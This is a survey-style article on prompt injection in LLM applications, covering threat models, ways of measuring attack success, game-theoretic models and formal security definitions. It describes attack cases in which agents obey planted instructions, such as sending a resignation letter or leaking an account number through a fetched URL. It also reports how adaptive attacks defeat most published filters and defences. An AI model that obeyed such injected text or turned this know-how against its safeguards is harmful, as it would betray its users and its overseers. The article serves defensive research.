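# Security against usability in LLM applications: formal threat models and the choice between defences

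## LLM applications, prompt attacks and threat models

An LLM application is a program that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and shows the model's reply to someone or acts on it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, document summarisers, tools that screen job applications and assistants that send email. Because these models follow instructions in ordinary language, anyone whose text reaches the model can try to instruct it. A prompt attack is text written to make the model depart from the task its developer set. Developers respond with defences such as filters, warnings, extra training and restrictions on what the application may do. Most defences also make the application worse for legitimate users, since it may refuse a harmless request, answer less well or lose a feature. An application's utility is how well it serves its legitimate users. Researchers study how to measure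 security and utility, and how to choose a defence when improving one reduces the other.

### How an application is put together

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple setup with a user, an application, the LLM behind it and an external resource such as the web. The application builds a prompt by joining an instruction s to some data x. The user gets back f(s ⊕ x), where f is the model and ⊕ means placing one piece of text after another. In a hiring tool, s might be an instruction to check whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming library, and x would be the text of the résumé.

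In most applications today, the developer writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and the user adds a request. The application may also fetch relevant documents. In an agent, the model also calls tools, for instance to read a file or send an email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop. The model receives the prompts and any fetched documents, may reason in writing about what to do, and writes a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, and the loop starts again.

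Wang and colleagues class the developer's and user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and document databases and training data as partly trusted. That suits a personal assistant working for its owner, but users of a public chatbot warrant less trust. In both cases, all the text ends up in the same context, whatever its source.

### Instructions, data and the missing boundary

A developer wants the model to carry out instructions but only process data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues note in *ASIDE* (2025) that current LLM architectures have no built-in mechanism for telling the two apart. Developers mark the difference with explanatory sentences or special separators, but the model processes these as more input and may not follow them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection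 (it may be worse)*, that "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts what text comes next from all the text so far.

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and hoped for an equivalent defence for language models. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

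Changes to a model's architecture can help it separate instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues rotate the vectors that represent words of data, so that the same word has one form in an instruction and another in data. On average across the models they tested, this cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. These reductions are useful, but the method is still much less reliable than a parameterised query. The application must also know beforehand which text is data.

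Prompt attacks reach the model by two routes. In a direct attack, the attacker types the prompt. Willison gives an example from Riley Goodside, in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text from English to French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and the model did so. In an indirect attack, or indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked a web-browsing agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Indirect attacks often harm the user, whereas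 direct attacks harm the developer or third parties.

Liu and colleagues formally defined the indirect case. The user wants a target task done, with instruction s and data x. A prompt injection attack modifies x so that the application accomplishes an injected task, chosen by the attacker, instead of the target task. An evaluator can therefore judge an attack's success by checking whether the application did the injected task. But the definition assumes that everyone knows which instructions belong to the user's task, and that is sometimes unclear. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is content to report. If the user told the agent to do whatever the document asks, the agent should send the report. A filter that examines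 only the sentence will therefore be wrong in one of the two situations, however well it is trained.

### Where defences act

Liu and colleagues divided defences into prevention, which tries to keep the application on its task despite an attack, and detection, which tries to spot the attack. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, still uses that division. Sorting defences by where they act is more helpful for studying their effect on usability, because where a defence acts largely determines what legitimate users could lose.

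Input filters examine text before it reaches the model and block whatever resembles an attack. Some measure how statistically odd the text is, some are small trained classifiers, and some use a second LLM to classify the text. Their typical drawback is that they also block some harmless requests. They also have trouble with persuasive attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real-world attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible stories, and reports that filters do not usually catch them. Detecting such an attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context needed to judge it.

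A second group of defences works inside the model, through instructions or training. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect attacks on agents, "instructional hardening" puts the original task in brackets and tells the model to ignore any instructions it later finds in files or program output. StruQ, a training method reviewed in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), separates instructions and data into structured channels and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction channel. Other developers train models to rank some sources of instructions above others, which, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), reduces the risk without eliminating it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) points out that all these internal defences alter the model's answers, so a user may get a worse reply and it can be hard to tell whether the defence detected anything.

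Output filters check the reply before it leaves the application. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attackers who tried to extract secrets from the system prompt. The output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter only had to look for a known set of secret values, whereas an input filter has to recognise unlimited ways of asking for them. The result should hold for other applications where the developer can list in advance what must not be disclosed. It offers little help to an email assistant, where the harmful output may be an ordinary message that the user did not want to send.

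In agents, the application can also defend itself by cleaning the content that a tool returns. One defence in *INFUSE* has a language model paraphrase each tool result as neutral, factual information, leaving code, file paths and numbers unchanged. This is meant to remove the tone of command from any text an attacker planted. However, ordinary documents also contain many commands. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions requests in emails, setup steps in documentation and obligations in legal texts, all of which a translator or editor has to preserve.

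Developers who limit an agent's tools assume that some attacks will get through and try to restrict the damage. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools. OpenAI compares agents to customer-service staff, whose refunds are capped because some callers will deceive them. In ChatGPT, a safeguard checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Such limits interrupt users and prevent the agent from doing some tasks it could do before.

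The most thorough restriction is an architecture that keeps untrusted text away from planning. One component receives only the trusted request and plans the steps. Another processes the untrusted material but cannot change the plan. This works well when the request fixes the steps in advance, but badly when the right next step depends on something the agent has yet to read, such as a configuration file. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks contain only tasks whose steps are fixed in advance, and so overestimate the utility of defences that isolate or reject outside content.

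Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 18 deal with the text going into or out of the model, 7 with the model itself and 16 with the agent's actions. Developers can also combine several defences in a fixed order, called a defence stack.

### What a threat model states

A threat model describes the attack that a defence is supposed to withstand. It specifies who the attacker is, what they control, what they can see, what they want, and what counts as a failure of the defence. Without a threat model, the claim that an application is secure has no definite meaning.

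In the threat model of Liu and colleagues, the attacker can insert any text into the data but cannot change the instruction or the model. The attacker knows that the application uses an LLM, but not which one or with what instructions, and wants the application to return a response of the attacker's choosing. In the model of Hermon and colleagues, the LLM, M, receives a trusted instruction s and untrusted data d. The attacker adds text z to the data, giving d_z, and the output is y = M(s, d_z). The defence fails if y reflects the directive in z. The attacker must choose z beforehand, without seeing how the model responds.

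An adaptive attacker, who learns how a defence behaves and changes the attack in response, may defeat a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list. Liu and colleagues therefore give more credit to a defence that holds against attackers with more knowledge and capabilities. A threat model can also leave out attacks that take effect later. Chang and colleagues discuss assistants with long-term memory, where a defence may limit what an untrusted document can trigger immediately but not cover an instruction that the assistant stores and later reads back as trusted guidance.

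The usual threat model omits legitimate users, which Pfister and colleagues count as one of its main shortcomings. The omission is understandable, since a threat model is meant to describe an adversary. It also does little harm where a defence barely affects legitimate users. A parameterised query, for example, stops SQL injection but still accepts a customer name such as O'Brien. Defences for LLM applications usually do affect legitimate users, because they either classify text by its purpose, sometimes wrongly, or change a model that everyone uses.

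### The defence that blocks everything

A ranking of defences for LLM applications needs to take into account their effect on legitimate users as well as their security. The simplest defence is to block every input. This stops every attack, whatever the attacker knows and however long they keep trying, so no other defence can beat it on security alone. But as Pfister and colleagues observe, it also makes the application unusable.

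For a filter that either blocks a request or lets it pass, we can make both measurements by counting requests. A hit is an attack the filter blocks, and a miss is an attack it lets through. A false positive is a legitimate request it blocks. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of legitimate requests.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of filters on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts. The table gives approximate counts for three of these filters, calculated from the published rates, and for the two extreme policies.

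| Defence | Hits | Misses | False positives | Legitimate requests passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 0 | 1,844 | 0 | 9,543 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 315 | 1,529 | 9 | 9,534 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 1,776 | 68 | 40 | 9,503 |
| NeMo-style input check | 1,562 | 282 | 3,460 | 6,083 |
| Block everything | 1,844 | 0 | 9,543 | 0 |

OpenAI Moderation is a service that scores text for harmful content, DeBERTa is a small language model that Zizzo and colleagues trained to recognise malicious prompts, and the NeMo-style check asks an LLM to vet each prompt. The NeMo-style check catches far more malicious prompts than OpenAI Moderation, but it also blocks 36% of legitimate requests, compared with 0.1% for OpenAI Moderation. Overall accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter handles correctly, is not enough to compare defences either, because most of the test prompts are benign. Using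 no defence scores 84%, while the NeMo-style check scores 67%.

DeBERTa does better than the NeMo-style check on both measures, but it had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collections. On collections it had not trained on, its false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to about 3%.

The number of legitimate requests blocked for each attack stopped also depends on how common attacks are. About one prompt in six in this test is malicious, and the NeMo-style check blocks roughly two legitimate requests for every attack it stops. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, it would block more than 400 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped.

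### From usable security to joint models

Computer security had to balance protection against usability long before LLMs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "psychological acceptability" among its design principles for protecting stored information. In the wording that *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security* reproduces, the interface should be easy enough that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". Researchers in usable security, the field that grew from this concern, typically worried that people would misuse or avoid a clumsy protection, such as a password rule. With LLM applications, the user may do everything right and still get a refusal or a poorer answer.

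Work on prompt attacks began with examples. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in a September 2022 post, and Greshake and colleagues extended it to indirect attacks a few months later. Liu and colleagues observed that the literature consisted mostly of case studies. Their paper (2023; conference version 2024) formally defined prompt injection and tested 5 attacks and 10 defences on 10 models and 7 tasks. They found no defence sufficient, and some prevention methods considerably reduced performance on the target task even with no attack present. Researchers were by then measuring utility, but the threat model did not yet include it. Pfister and colleagues added it in 2025 with D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model, which represents attackers and legitimate users separately and combines the results for both in a single quantity for the developer to maximise.

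## Measuring security by how often attackers succeed

Researchers usually measure the security of an LLM application by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in which the attacker achieves their goal. For agents, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, define the rate over complete runs. A run τ contains the developer's instructions, the user's task, and everything the agent then does and reads. A checking program Φ returns 1 if the run accomplished the attacker's task and 0 if it did not. Over n attacked runs,

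ASR = (Φ(τ₁) + … + Φ(τₙ)) / n.

An attack success rate (ASR) of 5% describes the result of one test, but developers want to know how likely attacks are to succeed against the application in use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. That probability has no definite value without a threat model, which must also state how many tries count as one attack. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if they estimate comparable probabilities.

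### What the evaluator has to fix

The choice of attacks can distort the result before any defence is tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of jailbreaking, a direct attack that tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The study used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. Ten of them were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might violate it, and answering two clearly would not. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a higher ASR without being any less secure.

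The evaluator also has to decide what to divide by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The ASR is therefore 12.8% per submission but 3.2% per chat. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so they submitted the more promising attempts.

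Attackers do better when they can see more. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final text. Attackers also do better when they know how the defence works. One defence they tested, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The researchers' automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

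Finally, the evaluator must decide what counts as a successful attack. Tests of filters, such as the one by Zizzo and colleagues, count the malicious prompts that a filter fails to detect, but an undetected prompt may still achieve nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read a planted instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and correctly answered the user's question about appointments. A detection test would record a miss here, while a test of whether the attacker reached their goal would record a failed attack.

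The difference is largest for defences that let the model be fooled but check its actions. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) put a program between the model and its tools that permits only the calls a task requires. Two open-weight models attempted the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of attacked runs, but the program allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. An evaluator who counted only attempts would conclude that this defence hardly works.

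Many evaluations use another LLM to judge success, and its mistakes also affect the ASR. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two applications, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. For the first application, it identifies 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured attack success rate of 46%. For the second, it identifies 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, which gives 60%. The second application looks considerably less secure, although attacks succeed equally often against both.

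### Success within k tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% with 392 responses per goal and another scored 31% with one response per goal. They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat the same plain questions 50 times, with no jailbreaking method and at a setting that made its answers vary widely, and succeeded for 83% of the questions.

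The formula assumes that the tries differ. If the attacker sends the same text each time and the application always responds in the same way, the hundredth try adds nothing to the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the tries were different.

The formula also assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve. If tries succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 1%. After 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, while the formula predicts 63%. Real results show the same pattern. In its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5, the AI company Anthropic reports giving an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of tries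 succeeded. From that average, the formula predicts at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict 38% and 99% for the last two.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better formula for this situation. They assume that each goal has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. If its parameters are a and b, then for large N the success rate within N tries is approximately

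1 − C · N⁻ᵃ, where C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The share of goals not yet achieved now falls much more slowly. If a = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries reduces that share to about 40% of what it was. Using 100 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted success within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

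Because goals differ in difficulty, the number of tries can also change a ranking. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth. In Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that involve operating a computer, whether the model was more secure with extended reasoning also depended on the number of tries. With extended reasoning, 7.14% of tries succeeded, and the attacker broke 7 of 14 scenarios within 200 tries each. Without it, 6.21% of tries succeeded, but the attacker broke 9 scenarios.

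The independence assumption also fails when attackers learn. A refusal may tell the attacker what the defence objects to, so the next try has a better chance. Let pᵢ be the probability that try i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The probability of success within k tries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If p₁ is 1% and the chance rises by one percentage point with each failure, an attacker succeeds within ten tries 43% of the time, over four times the rate for an attacker who does not learn. The chance can also fall, because repeated attempts make detection more likely, as Anthropic notes. An ASR per try captures neither effect, which is one reason D-SEC counts whole attacker sessions (the attacker failure rate) and the number of attacks needed per exploit.

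### Fixed tests, average attackers and the best attacker

Let S(a, d) be the probability that attacker a succeeds against defence d, within whatever number of tries the threat model allows. Evaluators may report any of three quantities, often under the same name:

- Success on a fixed test set is the share of attacks x₁, …, xₙ, all chosen in advance, that get past d.
- Average success is A(d) = E[S(a, d)], where a is drawn at random from some population of attackers.
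- Worst-case success is W(d) = maxₐ S(a, d), the success rate of the best attacker against this particular defence.

A defence can do well on average but badly in the worst case. For example, a hypothetical application might face 100 attackers, of whom 95 are casual users copying attacks they found online and 5 are experts who study the defence. Its developer can either install a filter that recognises known attacks or limit what the application's tools can do.

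| Success rate | Filter | Tool limits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed test set of known attacks | 1% | 9% |
| Each casual attacker | 2% | 10% |
| Each expert | 90% | 15% |
| Average over all 100 attackers | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Best attacker | 90% | 15% |

The filter does better on the fixed test set and on average success, but the tool limits do far better against the best attacker. The average depends on who is attacking, and if more than about 10% of the attackers were experts, the tool limits would do better on average too. An expert who published a working attack could quickly have the same effect, because casual users could then copy it. Average success is therefore most informative when attacks are hard to share and each success does limited harm. Otherwise, worst-case success matters more.

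Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of two programs that check the details of an agent's tool calls, one written naively and the other more carefully. Single attacks succeeded 15% of the time against both, so a fixed test would have shown no difference between them. When the attacker could try up to 25 times and vary the details, the success rates were 85% against the naive program and 31% against the more careful one.

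### When the defender commits first

Developers usually have to deploy a defence before attackers respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a choice, and a follower observes it and picks the best response. Suppose a successful attack is worth v to the attacker and costs the defender L, while c(a) is the cost of attacking in manner a and C(d) is the cost of defence d. The defender's problem is

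choose d to minimise C(d) + L · S(a\*(d), d),

where a\*(d) is the attack that maximises v · S(a, d) − c(a).

If attacking requires no resources, S(a\*(d), d) is the worst-case success rate W(d). The solution then depends heavily on what C(d) includes. If C(d) leaves out the harm to legitimate users and blocking adds little to C(d), the best choice is to block everything.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to jailbreaking conversations. In each round the defender commits to a response, then the attacker sees it and writes the next prompt. Both players know the whole history, and the attacker always has a unique best response. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both 0. Han and Zhu define an equilibrium in which both players choose optimally after every possible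 history, but note that nobody can compute it because the number of possible prompts is unbounded. They replace it with a local condition, which requires that the current prompt fails and that similar prompts succeed on average no more than a small share ε of the time.

The paper offers definitions and experiments but no theorem. Its defence simulates possible attacks and blocks prompts that closely resemble successful ones. Over 200 rounds with the model DeepSeek-V3, it cut the stronger of two automated attackers from an average of 79.0 jailbreaks to 39.4. The payoffs are a weak point because the defender loses nothing by blocking a harmless prompt, so refusing every prompt would be an optimal strategy. The assumption of a unique best response is also hard to justify, since every successful jailbreak has a payoff of exactly 1 and many prompts may be equally good.

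In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) begin with a defender who keeps finding and repairing weaknesses. They assume that every repair works, that later updates never undo it, and that each remaining attack has a probability of at least ε of being discovered in each round. If there are N possible attacks, the probability that any of them still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually stops all N attacks. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because the application accepts longer conversations, the defender still eventually stops each particular attack. But there may never be a time when every attack fails, and an adaptive attacker needs only one that works.

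They then ask how much a defender should spend. The attacker chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching for a weakness, and finds one at rate ra. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m. If the attacker gets there first, which happens with probability ra / (ra + m), the attacker benefits until the defender repairs the damage, at rate μ. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker has exactly one best level of effort, and that this level is zero whenever

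m · μ ≥ v · r / c,

where v is the attacker's benefit per unit of time and c the cost per unit of effort. The defender can therefore deter attacks by finding weaknesses faster, repairing damage faster, or both.

They also prove that the defender's problem always has a solution and that this solution may not deter the attacker. In their numerical example, v = 4 and r = c = 1, so deterrence requires m · μ to be at least 4. With m = μ = 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. At one set of prices, the defender does best by raising m to about 1.09 and μ to about 1.63. This still leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise, because deterrence would cost more than the losses it prevented. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks. The model includes the defender's spending on testing and repair, but not any harm that the resulting defences do to legitimate users.

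### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested how far results on fixed test sets are from worst-case success. They attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations. The team used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient-based optimisation, and held a competition with over 500 human participants. ASRs exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

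Defences of every type in the study failed. Two methods that alter the prompt to emphasise the user's task had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark and above 95% under adaptive attack. The ASR for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist indirect attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters had ASRs above 90%, and the fourth, PIGuard, had 71%. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

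These figures should not be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and warn that the results are not necessarily comparable. They also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, by contrast, an expensive attack may not be worth attempting. Cost is a reasonable consideration when each attack works on only one target, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can spread the expense over thousands of users of the same application. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks. A filter may therefore lower attackers' average success rate considerably while doing little to lower it in the worst case.

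He and colleagues found a smaller gap. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the ASR rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B. The average rise over two models was 15.8 percentage points. Part of the rise may reflect the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that He and colleagues had selected as vulnerable. Their adaptive attackers saw only the application's behaviour.

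Such experiments cannot measure W(d) exactly. The strongest attack that researchers find gives only a lower bound, because a stronger one may exist. A low ASR under adaptive attack is therefore only as convincing as the effort that went into the attack, including for adversarially trained models such as SecPO.

### Testing defences that act outside the model

The twelve defences either change the model and its prompts or try to recognise attacks. Other defences leave the model alone and use ordinary software to decide which of its actions to allow. Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that researchers had tested these mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that had made the earlier defences look strong. They proposed a protocol for testing them adaptively:

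- The attacker knows the defence's rules and adapts to them. Attacks should include attempts to disguise where text came from, to persuade users to approve harmful actions, and to leak information by indirect routes.
- The evaluator measures success by the actions the agent takes, and also records how much utility remains compared with no defence, how often the application asks users for approval, and how much extra computation the defence needs.

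In their first run, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary software performs the check, but a language model writes the rules and can update them as the agent works. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and its tasks came from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks on agents. They compared the benchmark's standard attack with one they wrote to mislead the model that updates the rules. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

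| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASR, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| ASR, Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| ASR, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced the mean ASR to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. But the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it is a poor guide to what the best attacker could achieve. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's wording, which they chose to look harmless to the model updating the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who used the better of the two attacks on each application would have averaged an ASR of 4.8%. Attacks on the workspace tasks failed even without Progent, so those tasks cannot show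 whether it helps. Progent also reduced utility under attack by two-fifths, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The run covered only part of the protocol, with one defence, one weak model and one type of hand-written adaptive attack. Progent's developers had reported ASRs of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so the result is consistent with theirs. The run does not show how Progent would fare against the kind of sustained optimisation that Nasr and colleagues used.

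Aljumaily and colleagues simulated persistent attacks in November 2026. Defences based on prompts and detectors let through 7% to 29% of single attacks, and all of them failed within 25 adaptive tries. Against a program that permits only the calls a task requires, attackers' success rate rose from 4% with one try to 8% with 25. However, the simulation assumes that prompts and detectors weaken with every try, and the evidence for this is mixed. In tests with real models, marked-up text combined with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, which Aljumaily and colleagues say contradicts their assumption. Those tests used only fixed attacks, so they do not show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

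## Security as a guarantee about untrusted text

An attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacks that testers tried. Researchers can also define security as a property that must hold for every attack of a stated kind, and then try to prove that an application has it. Such a proof doesn't depend on how inventive the testers were, but it needs a mathematical model of the application and a definition of security that rules out harmful behaviour while still letting the agent do useful work. The oldest definition is too strict to allow that work.

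### Noninterference and the calendar assistant

Noninterference divides a program's inputs into secret and public ones and considers an observer who sees part of what the program does. The program satisfies noninterference if what the observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Let Obs(x, s) be what the observer sees when the public inputs are x and the secrets are s. Then

Obs(x, s₁) = Obs(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂.

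For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the public inputs include any text the attacker sends. The observer is the attacker, who sees the messages that reach them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a calendar assistant to show why noninterference is too strict. The assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sent them. If the user's calendar changes, the reply to the same email changes too, so the assistant violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it and the model does exactly what the user wants.

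The traditional remedy is declassification, which weakens noninterference with a policy that specifies what the program may release. Here the policy would allow the calendar to be released. But somebody has to write a policy for every task, and a policy about what the agent may release doesn't describe what a prompt attack adds.

Suppose the attacker's email tells the assistant to send the user's availability, and the assistant does so. The attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. A simpler rule that calls an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an instruction in untrusted text would still call this agent insecure.

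### Relative security

Dongol's alternative is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that nobody can trick. The idea comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre, where researchers compare a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order. It applies to agents that plan before they read:

1. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.
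2. The agent carries out the plan and uses the language model for steps such as summarising an email. Once the model has read untrusted text, it may obey an instruction in that text and make a tool call that the plan does not contain.
3. A monitor allows or denies every tool call and every attempt to read untrusted content.
4. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text.

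Let Sec(r) be the secrets in a run r, Act(r) the text the attacker sends and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂). The attacker did the same thing both times, so the difference in what they saw tells them something about the secrets. The agent is relatively secure if,

for any two runs r₁, r₂ of the real agent that leak, the reference agent has two runs v₁, v₂ that also leak, with Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁) and Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂).

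Each reference run must also start with the same stored data as its corresponding real run. The attacker must send the same text in both reference runs, but this text may differ from the text used against the real agent. Nobody needs to write a release policy, because whatever the task reveals without an attack serves as the policy.

Dongol tests the definition on small examples. In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and an email from the attacker gets the model to fetch an address containing the account number. Different account numbers produce different requests, so the attacker can tell the account numbers apart. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it doesn't have this leak, and Alice's agent is therefore insecure under the definition.

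Fenced Summariser is the same agent with a monitor that withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still attempts the call, but the monitor blocks it, so the attacker sees nothing.

In Meeting Reply, an attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the calendar, without requesting a meeting. In Reset Code, the same assistant also has access to a private reset code, and the attacker's email gets it to send the code as well.

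| Agent | Revealed by the attack | Revealed by the reference agent to some email | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | Account number | Nothing | No |
| Fenced Summariser | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Meeting Reply | Calendar | Calendar | Yes |
| Reset Code | Reset code | Calendar only | No |

The verdict on Meeting Reply depends on letting the reference agent receive a different email from the attacker's. The reference agent would send nothing in response to the attacker's email, but it would send the calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. The verdict applies only to this attack. In Reset Code, a different attack on nearly the same agent can cause a leak.

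Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. An agent might tell callers whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN correctly, and an attack might make it send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, an attacker of the reference agent could tell them apart by guessing one. Every leak therefore has a counterpart, and the agent counts as relatively secure, although the attack reveals the PIN at once and an honest run reveals only whether one guess was right. The PIN agent fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which fixes in advance the text the reference agent receives in response to each attack, without regard to the secrets.

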